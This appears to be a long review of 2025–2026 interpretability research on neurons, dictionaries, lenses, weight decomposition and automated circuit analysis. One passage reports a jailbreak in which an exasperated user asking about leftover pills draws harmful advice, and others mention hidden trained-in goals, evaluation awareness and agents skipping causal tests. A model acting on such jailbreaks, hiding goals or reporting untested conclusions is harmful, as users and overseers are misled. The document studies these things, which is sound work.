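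To test the first, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, which left 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts. This raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

The 2.9% rise is an average, so the weak activations may still matter a good deal in a few places. Suppose the loss, measured with natural logarithms, starts at 2.0 and rises by 0.058. The model's predictions could be slightly worse everywhere, or 99 tokens in 100 could be unaffected while the loss on the hundredth rises by 5.8, which divides the probability of the right token by about 330. An auditor may care most about such rare cases.

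For the second test, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron on a given text and which later ones used its output. They then grouped these small circuits into "modes", each a role in the computation, so two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one whose effects far outweighed the others'. One neuron's main mode, for instance, is about Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

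### What the descriptions can predict

The third test used short descriptions that AI agents wrote after experimenting on each neuron. A judge model read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire on that passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text makes this fairly easy, because checking whether a passage mentions Colorado is nearly enough to tell whether it activates the Colorado neuron. A description could pass without specifying whether the neuron also responds to Denver or Utah. The accuracy would also mislead anyone scanning ordinary text for a rare event. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, a judge that errs 5% of the time on both kinds of passage would find 95 of the 100 real cases among 100,000 passages. It would also raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right.

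The researchers also set a harder task. The judge had to simulate the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, and the researchers then replaced the real activations in the model with the simulated ones. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and a good simulation should repair that damage. At high activations, the simulations repaired 73% of the restorable damage. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and 0.008 of that was restorable, a score of 73% would mean recovering about 0.0058.

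This score is the more informative of the two because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires and at which token, and because the model itself is used to grade the answer. It shows that a few words of English can capture most of a strongly active neuron's contribution. The missing 27% is still a lot if the aim is to replace the model's computation with a written account. The test also covers only one neuron at a time. If descriptions replaced the neurons in every layer, each layer's errors would carry into the next, as they do in replacement models built from transcoders.

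The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This rules out the worry that a description based on a list of examples only summarises those examples.

### Reading what a neuron writes

The work described so far starts from what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, instead asked what a neuron contributes to the output. They reasoned that a neuron with a mixed set of triggers might still have a single effect on the output.

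One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, although judged by its triggers alone it is a textbook polysemantic neuron. An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not include the name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the negative of its output weight vector, −w, promotes "John".

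To find out which tokens a vector promotes, researchers can multiply it by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. For a neuron in the middle of the model, this ignores everything that later layers do to the vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes the later layers into account.

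A Jacobian is a table of slopes. It records how much each entry of the final stream moves when one nudges each entry of the stream at an earlier layer l. The slopes differ from token to token, so the researchers average them over a large number of positions to get a single table J(l). The lens then treats a vector v as follows:

readout of v = unembedding × normalise(J(l) v)

An invented example with two entries shows the difference this makes. Let w be (1, 0), and suppose a small change to the first entry at layer l changes the final stream's first entry by half as much and its second by twice as much. Then J(l) w is (0.5, 2). If the unembedding scores "Paris" by the first entry and "John" by the second, the lens ranks "John" well above "Paris" (normalisation rescales both scores without changing their order). Multiplying w directly by the unembedding would instead give "Paris" a score of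 1 and "John" a score of 0.

Averaging is also the lens's weak point, because some positions have very noisy slopes that spoil the average, as Anthropic explains in its *Circuits Updates* for October 2026. An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one, which mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Both versions still give one table per layer, so they describe a vector's typical effect, which may differ from its effect in a particular sentence. Their output is also always tokens, which suits a neuron that promotes a name better than one that tracks where a line will end.

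Using the lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure covers only outputs, so the "John" neuron counts in favour of neurons, although researchers who sorted it by its triggers would have counted it against them. Outputs are what matter for steering, but a neuron that fires for both a hacking tool and the Bible is poorly suited to monitoring, even if it adds only one concept.

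They answered two older objections in the same way. The first was that representations change from layer to layer, so a vector that means "John" at layer 10 might mean nothing at layer 20. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. The second was that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. This was true, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can interpret them even though there are many.

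Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons for practical tasks. Unlike a dictionary or a probe, a neuron needs no further training or labelled examples. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, the neurons did about as well as trained methods, which makes them an attractive first thing to try. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. Experiments with neurons also suggested that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge hide it instead of removing it.

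### Circuits made of neurons

Readable neurons are of limited use if every behaviour involves too many of them to follow. In the early study of Pythia-70M, circuits of neurons were many times larger than circuits of learned features, which was one of the better arguments for using dictionaries of learned features.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits through MLP neurons, and report that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. On questions like the Dallas and Texas one, they found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering those neurons.

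Some of the advantage that researchers credited to learned features therefore came from how they had traced neurons. Neurons also have two advantages over any dictionary. They leave no reconstruction error, so nothing in the graph is uninterpretable by construction, and two teams that study the same model study the same neurons. But a circuit of neurons is no more certain to be unique than a circuit of features, because the network's redundancy lets different sets of edges support the same behaviour whichever unit researchers use.

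### What counts as one job?

Cammarata's 90% depends on the rater's criteria, as the essay itself notes. The share of poles with one job varies with the depth of the layer, what the rater counts as one thing, and above all how weak an activation the rater still considers. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump. One for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period. These are related to the neuron's main job, but whether they count as part of it is a matter of taste.

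Cammarata estimates that the share that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97% when only strong activations are counted, though the samples are relatively small. Measurements by Tigges and colleagues partly support this focus on strong activations, which account for most of the effect, but removing weak activations throughout the model still raises loss by 2.9%.

Some neurons that seem to have two unrelated functions turn out to have one. The *Titanic* neuron's triggers seemed unrelated until someone noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat". The tool had used only the text before the token. The "John" neuron's triggers also make sense only given the text that follows. But with enough freedom to consider shapes, spellings, next words and the neuron's history, a resourceful investigator can find something in common between almost any two inputs. A proposed connection is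 credible when it predicts a trigger that nobody has yet examined. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions pass a version of that test when agents use them to write new texts.

Other researchers work with the same neurons but do not assume that each has one function. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the texts that activate a neuron into clusters and describes each cluster separately. For one neuron, one cluster was about causation and another was about the use of prepositions. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva) starts from the evidence that single neurons often encode several concepts, and uses groups of neurons as its units instead. Both approaches still describe the model in terms of its own neurons, and neither depends on the 90% figure being right.

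The sceptics quoted by MIT Technology Review mostly raise other objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. He thinks researchers understand well under 1% of what goes on inside leading models. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

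The November studies address the first half of Potts's complaint, since the case no longer rests on one person's reading of neurons. They leave the second half unresolved, because even if every neuron had a one-line description, nobody would yet have explained how a few hundred thousand of them produce an answer.

### How many neurons work at once

The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the four families of ordinary (dense) models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about 20 times as many.

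| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

By comparison, the cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 active features on a typical token. This comparison favors the transcoder, because it left more than a fifth of the activations unexplained, while the neurons in the table keep nearly all of the model's predictive ability. Still, a dictionary is useful because it gives a short, though lossy, alternative to an accurate neuron-level account that is far too long to read.

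The test also makes the model that Goodfire studied look less sparse. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. A shared expert of 512 neurons would give this result, since 832 of 4,608 is 18%. When they ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12% were enough. The 7.8% figure was correct for the part of the model it described.

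Expert neurons may look selective partly because of the router. An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, which are often similar, so its neurons have little chance to respond to dissimilar ones. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. They also plan to test the 90% claim by labelling neurons.

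### Where superposition may remain

The idea of superposition could still be partly right even if neurons are readable. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) proposes that models at or near full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream has a greater need for compression. For example, the figures for the largest Gemma 3 imply about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a stream with a few thousand entries, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another.

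Linsefors argues that the drawbacks of overlap within the neurons would be too great. Features that share a direction interfere with each other, so noise would build up if the model computed with overlapping features as well as storing them. The model could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but that is probably not worth it.

This division would account for much of the evidence. It is consistent with Tigges and colleagues finding neurons with few roles, and it explains why a single entry of the residual stream is seldom useful to examine and why probes find concepts along directions. Dictionaries of the residual stream would still be useful. However, the argument is mostly theoretical, and one of its four reasons depends on a method that starts from neither neurons nor features.

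### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into pieces, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits the activations that those weights produce. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They looked for pieces that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with the model needing only a few of them for any one input.

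In the simplest form, a table of weights W becomes a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction:

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Given an input x, piece c multiplies its output direction u_c by v_c · x. If v_c · x is zero, the piece does nothing and can be removed for that input. For example, on a prompt about the Colosseum, a piece that maps "Colosseum" to "Rome" would be active, while one that maps "Louvre" to "Paris" could be removed.

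A table of weights can be split exactly into a sum of pieces in many ways, and training favors splits in which few pieces are active at once. Take the table that returns a two-entry input unchanged. It is the sum of a piece that reads and writes (1, 0) and a piece that reads and writes (0, 1). It is also the sum of two pieces along the diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). On the input (1, 0), the first split uses one piece and the second uses both. Training will therefore favor the first split if the model's inputs lie mostly along the axes, and the second if they lie mostly along the diagonals. The right way to split the weights depends on the data, as the right dictionary does.

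The first version required a lot of computation, because each piece was as large as the full set of weights, and it was tested only on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation by using pieces of the simple form above. For each input, a small helper network assigns every piece an importance between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and training requires the output to stay the same. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can be scaled to anything from zero to full strength.

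If training only ever removed all the "unimportant" pieces together, two of them could have large effects that went undetected because they cancelled out. Scaling the pieces by different random amounts breaks the cancellation, so the effects can be detected.

Unlike a transcoder, a weight decomposition splits the model itself into pieces that add up to it, so there is no substitute whose faithfulness needs checking. It applies to attention as well as MLP layers. But a decomposition can be exact and still divide the weights in the wrong places, just as an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features. Researchers can check a decomposition of a toy model because they know what mechanisms it contains, but they can't check one of a language model this way.

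Linsefors's fourth reason comes from VPD, a later version that Goodfire has applied to a language model. The resulting decomposition has fewer working pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers held many more mechanisms than neurons, as superposition implies, we would expect more pieces than neurons. This is useful independent evidence, but it is only as reliable as the decomposition.

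### Training a model to have small circuits

The remaining option is to train a model that is easy to interpret instead of untangling an ordinary one. In November 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Leo Gao did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. After every training step, the team kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

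They trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two continuations. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit consists of two neurons in the first MLP layer, one attention head in a much later layer, and five entries of the residual stream. One neuron is active on any quotation mark. The other distinguishes the two kinds, with a positive value on a double mark and a negative value on a single one. At the end of the string, the head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its kind. A reader can follow every connection, which is possible for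 almost no circuit from an ordinary language model.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole context. This average shrinks as the text grows, from 0.1 for one bracket in 10 tokens to 0.01 for one in 100. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would cause mistakes, and they did, which is stronger evidence for their account of the circuit than correct outputs would be.

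Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models with the same ability. Making the weights sparser gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. GPT-3, by comparison, has 175 billion weights. Sparse models are too expensive for anyone to choose them for commercial use, so they are more useful for research than as replacements for ordinary models.

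To apply this approach to existing models, the team tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps at each layer that convert the activations of one into those of the other. A change to a readable unit in the sparse model then corresponds to a change in the ordinary one. The results were preliminary, and researchers are again studying a substitute and must show that the original works the same way.

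## How much of the work can be automated?

Dictionaries with tens of millions of features and models with over a million neurons contain far more units than people could study one by one, so researchers give as much of the work as they can to language models. This has automated the early steps much more fully than the last one.

| Step | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding units | Almost fully automatic. People still choose the method, the layer and the size of the dictionary. |
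| Labelling them | Automatic and cheap, but many labels are vague or incomplete. |
| Grouping them | Automatic on small open models, and about as good as human grouping by automatic measures. |
| Proposing a mechanism | Agents can do it, and their hypotheses usually fit what they observed. |
| Testing it | Agents can run interventions, but they often skip them, plan weak ones or fail to get their code to run. |

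### Writing and scoring labels

Automatic labelling generally follows the method that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied to the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023. One language model, the explainer, reads texts that activate a unit and briefly describes what they have in common. Another, the simulator, uses only this description to predict how active the unit will be on each token of a text. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. A simpler scoring method, detection, only requires a judge model to identify which passages will activate the unit.

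Both tests can give a high score to a label that leaves out most of what a unit responds to. In this invented example, an explainer has seen only a feature's strongest activations and labelled it "chess":

| Passage | Real activation | Predicted from "chess" |
|---|---|---|
| a chess opening | 10 | 10 |
| a world chess final | 9 | 10 |
| a game of draughts | 2 | 0 |
| the rules of Go | 2 | 0 |
| a card tournament | 1 | 0 |
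| a crossword | 1 | 0 |
| a bus timetable | 0 | 0 |
| a soup recipe | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.98 because the two large values dominate it, yet the label misses four of the six passages that activate the feature. The label would score 100% on a detection test that used only the two chess passages and the two inactive ones, but 50%, no better than guessing, on a test that used all eight. If the feature had 20 weak activations of 1 for every strong one of 10 in real text, the label would miss two-thirds of the feature's total activation.

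A label can also score well for the wrong reason. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat the OpenAI team's warning that the score cannot distinguish what a unit responds to from something that occurs alongside it. If every chess passage in the test contained chess notation, the label "chess" would score well for a feature that responds only to the notation, even though that feature would not respond to a novel about a chess player.

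Labels have improved since 2023. Many explainers now also use the output tokens a unit promotes, and the most thorough systems, like that of Tigges and colleagues, let an agent experiment on the unit before describing it. But whether a label scores well still depends on which activations the test includes.

### Annotating attribution graphs

Attribution graphs have required more human work. Annotating one can take a researcher one to two hours, mostly to work out which features belong together. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried about the simplest way to automate this on graphs of Gemma 2 2B. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reads five activating texts for each feature, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and writes a description. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into groups, assigns the rest in batches, merges duplicate groups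 and drops irrelevant ones. This costs three to six cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of about 585.

The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a model read a description of a group of features and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for human-made groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size, against 10% for guessing. When it had to pick out texts that activate the group's features, it scored about 82% for both kinds of group. The 81% probably overstates how good the automatic groups are, because the pipeline formed them from the same kind of machine-written descriptions that the test used.

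For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas and Texas, the pipeline found a group of features for the intermediate state or country. Switching these groups off made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to reveal the structure that earlier studies had found. The pipeline ignores where in the model a feature sits and which other features it influences, though a person reading the graph would use both.

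Automated annotation also lets researchers search for behaviour they had not thought to study. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, which would have taken a person at least 1,000 hours, at one to two hours each. Another model rated how interesting each graph was, and the researchers read the top ten, of which two seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma continues "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers are active although the text never mentions water, and the model goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This may be another case of planning, but researchers would need to use interventions to confirm it.

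*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a more elaborate system that groups MLP neurons by what they do on the prompts under study. It gives each neuron an "attribution profile", which records how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers, so a label based on nearby text will often miss the cause.

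To decide whether two neurons belong together, ADAG compares their inputs and their outputs separately and combines the results:

similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the cosine similarity of the inputs and b that of the outputs, with negative values set to zero. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore end up apart. A standard clustering method then forms the groups, though a person still chooses how many.

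ADAG writes 20 candidate labels for each group and keeps the one that the simulator scores highest. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, ADAG's labels predicted inputs about as well as a human expert's (0.774 against 0.779) and predicted outputs better (0.812 against 0.648), though ADAG had the advantage of 20 attempts per group.

The system's best result concerns a jailbreak that people had not already traced. A hurried user calls the model's earlier advice "ridiculous" and asks about five leftover pills, and the model sometimes recommends taking them all. It gave harmful advice in 28% of samples. The system had automatically labelled a group of 13 neurons "pills safety redirect", which suggested that they help prevent such advice. When Arora and colleagues switched the group off, the rate rose to 88%, although a fifth of the answers became incoherent. Doubling the activations of another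 group, which responds to the word "ridiculous", raised the rate to 90%, and switching that group off lowered it to 12%.

The other way to save money is to label fewer units. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, also from April, use a version of attribution patching to find the features of a cross-layer transcoder that matter for a task, and label only those. They also look for features that matter mainly in combination:

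synergy = effect of both − effect of one alone − effect of the other alone

If two features recover 0.02 and 0.10 of a behaviour separately but 0.30 together, their synergy is 0.18, and the method may keep a feature that would look negligible by itself. For example, it kept a feature for words beginning with J, which strengthens a later feature for first names.

With this correction, 50 features reproduced the model's predictions as well as 75 did without it, so a third fewer features need labels. A hundred well-chosen features did as well as about 4,000 drawn at random from the active ones. But on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", 50 features recovered only 30% of a small Llama model's preference for the right name and 34% of Gemma 2 2B's. Even 200 recovered only 43% and 55%, so much of the reduction in labelling comes from leaving a large part of the behaviour unexplained.

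PIE also scores its labels by checking whether texts written to fit a label activate the feature, whether the label separates strongly from weakly activating texts, and whether ordinary texts that fit the label activate the feature. The label "chess" would pass all three checks, because none of them tests whether other things also activate the feature.

### Models that describe activations in words

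Some researchers train a language model to describe a whole activation instead of explaining individual units. *Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen and colleagues, popularised one such approach in December 2025. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. A researcher might ask it whether the model suspects it is being tested. But training requires questions with known answers, and the oracle may answer any question with a plausible guess.

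Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions. Their system uses two models that begin as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short passages of English. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces an activation h′. Training reduces the error

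|h − h′|²

so the verbaliser learns to write whatever helps the reconstructor most. For three Claude models, the descriptions preserved 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

These descriptions have already helped researchers trace model behavior to its causes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied, and even before the message plausibly hinted at it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In another test, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model. Auditing agents given these descriptions could find the goal's root cause without seeing the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

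A description can be false even when the reconstruction error is low. Suppose the verbaliser described every angry message as "calm" and every calm message as "angry". Because the two models train together, the reconstructor would learn to reverse the words, and the error could be zero even though every description was wrong. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that a text can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without explaining it.

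Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guarded against such private codes by first training both models on ordinary summaries, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Reconstruction became only slightly worse when they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions still made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens.

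Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they have no comparable record of what the model "believes". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and that making the evaluations more realistic usually reduced these mentions. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing only a prompt's artificial style would produce the same pattern. The experiments are good evidence that something in the model tracks the difference between evaluations and ordinary use, but it is the verbaliser that describes this as a "belief".

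In November, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested how useful the descriptions are to an auditor (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*). Qwen3-8B identified the period of a book, the age of a blogger and the native language of an essayist more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use when asked directly.

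But after the first 100 rounds of training, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims during a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, whereas doing so throughout training made them vague. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, which an explanation of a mechanism ought to help predict.

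Compute is another limit. A description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer in a 10,000-token conversation requires generating about five million tokens.

### Agents that run experiments

Unlike a labeller, a research agent can choose an experiment, write the code, read the result and revise its hypothesis. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested one such agent, HyVE, on 84 small transformers whose algorithms they knew in advance. They gave it each model's circuit and asked what each component did, for 163 components in total. HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it and designs an intervention to test the proposal, with up to three attempts.

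The best version of the agent identified the overall task in 83% of the circuits, but its descriptions of individual components scored only 0.59 out of 1. The hypotheses were rarely the weak point, since human raters found that nearly all those from the three strongest models followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 93% of its code to run but designed weaker tests. These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer models should make fewer coding errors.

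Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the task as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time. Grading only the final answers would therefore not have revealed that about half of them lacked causal evidence.

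The agents also performed differently on a real model, Llama 3 8B, which uses a circuit of ten components to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the components correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had identified the most tasks on the small transformers, described one correctly and seven wrongly, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

Real models also have no known correct explanation to check an agent's answer against, so Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used published human explanations of six circuits. Their agent made 6,382 tool calls and came fairly close to the experts, but so did a model that read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own. Memorization may be part of the reason. When the researchers simply asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit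 for choosing between two names, it listed the components and their roles from the published paper.

Some of the human answers were doubtful too. One paper described an attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them, so an agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks.

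One proposed test needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. By this measure, the experts' groups of heads were more coherent on average than the agents' groups, and both were more coherent than random groups. The test can show that two heads are interchangeable, but not that a description of their job is correct.

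### Does quantity make up for weak checks?

The case for research agents is still strong. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because every experiment runs on a computer and interventions can test the results. An agent can patch thousands of components and run controls that people tend to skip, such as repeating an analysis on a network with random weights. Tan also argues that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

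A hypothetical example shows why the review matters. Suppose agents propose 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are right. A lenient test passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so 180 right and 160 wrong explanations survive, and almost half of the published list is wrong. Running ten times as many experiments of the same quality would produce ten times as many errors. If a stricter test still passes 90% of the right explanations but only 2% of the wrong ones, 180 right and 16 wrong explanations survive, and 92% of the list is right.

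Agents can help make tests stricter, but people first have to agree on how large an effect counts as success, on which prompts, and compared with which rival explanation. The field has no such standard, and the human explanations that might supply one are uncertain. Automation is therefore most useful for tests with a clear predicted answer, like the swap of Texas and California features. An agent can run that test on thousands of prompts and count the results, but it can't do the same for the claim that a model believes it is being tested until someone works out what else that belief would change.

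## Why does the work grow harder as models grow?

Agents can run the same test on thousands of prompts, but this helps only if the number of agents grows at least as fast as the work. A larger model has more concepts to find and many more connections between them, and people give it longer tasks. Researchers also want to show that an explanation holds on inputs they never tried, which can be extremely hard even for a small network.

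### More concepts, and rarer ones

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If that guess is right, the share found was closer to 1% than to the 3% his figures imply. Thirty million is roughly the size of the dictionary, and only about 12 million of its entries ever became active.

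There is better evidence that many features are missing. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary and found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it comes up. The team took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), counted how often each appeared in text like the training data, and looked for a matching feature. In all three dictionaries, a concept was as likely as not to have a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about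 a billion working features.

The cost of such a dictionary grows faster than its size. If an autoencoder has to see each concept a certain number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, N. Compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so

cost ∝ N × N = N²

Going from 12 million working features to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would take about 7,000 times as much compute for a single layer, by a crude extrapolation. Programs that skip inactive features would lower this figure, and a large share of dead features would raise it. Larger language models also need more features to reach the same reconstruction error at the same sparsity, according to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey that draws on OpenAI's experiments.

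The extra features might not even go to rare concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes how a dictionary could use them to cut common curves, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, into ever finer pieces. Suppose one more feature could represent a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens and lower the error by 1 each time. That would lower the average error per token by 0.00000001. If a curve is in use on one token in 100, training will instead use the feature to cut the curve more finely if this lowers the error on each of those tokens by more than 0.000001.

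The paper leaves open whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows how common the true features are or what shapes they form. In its experiments on artificial curves whose points also varied in strength, extra features soon stopped improving the autoencoders. If curves in real models are similar, the problem may not arise in practice.

A dictionary can capture a concept without having a single feature for it. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A useful dictionary may therefore need far fewer than a billion features, but someone searching it for New York City would have to recognise the combination.

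### Connections grow faster than concepts

Cross-layer transcoders make circuits shorter, but they get expensive as models get deeper. Features in the lowest of L layers need a table of directions for each of the L layers they write to, those in the next layer need L − 1 tables, and so on:

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

A cross-layer transcoder needs 171 tables for a model with 18 layers and 5,050 for one with 100. Anthropic's 18-layer research model needs only 153 because its lowest layer has no MLP. Ordinary transcoders need one table per layer.

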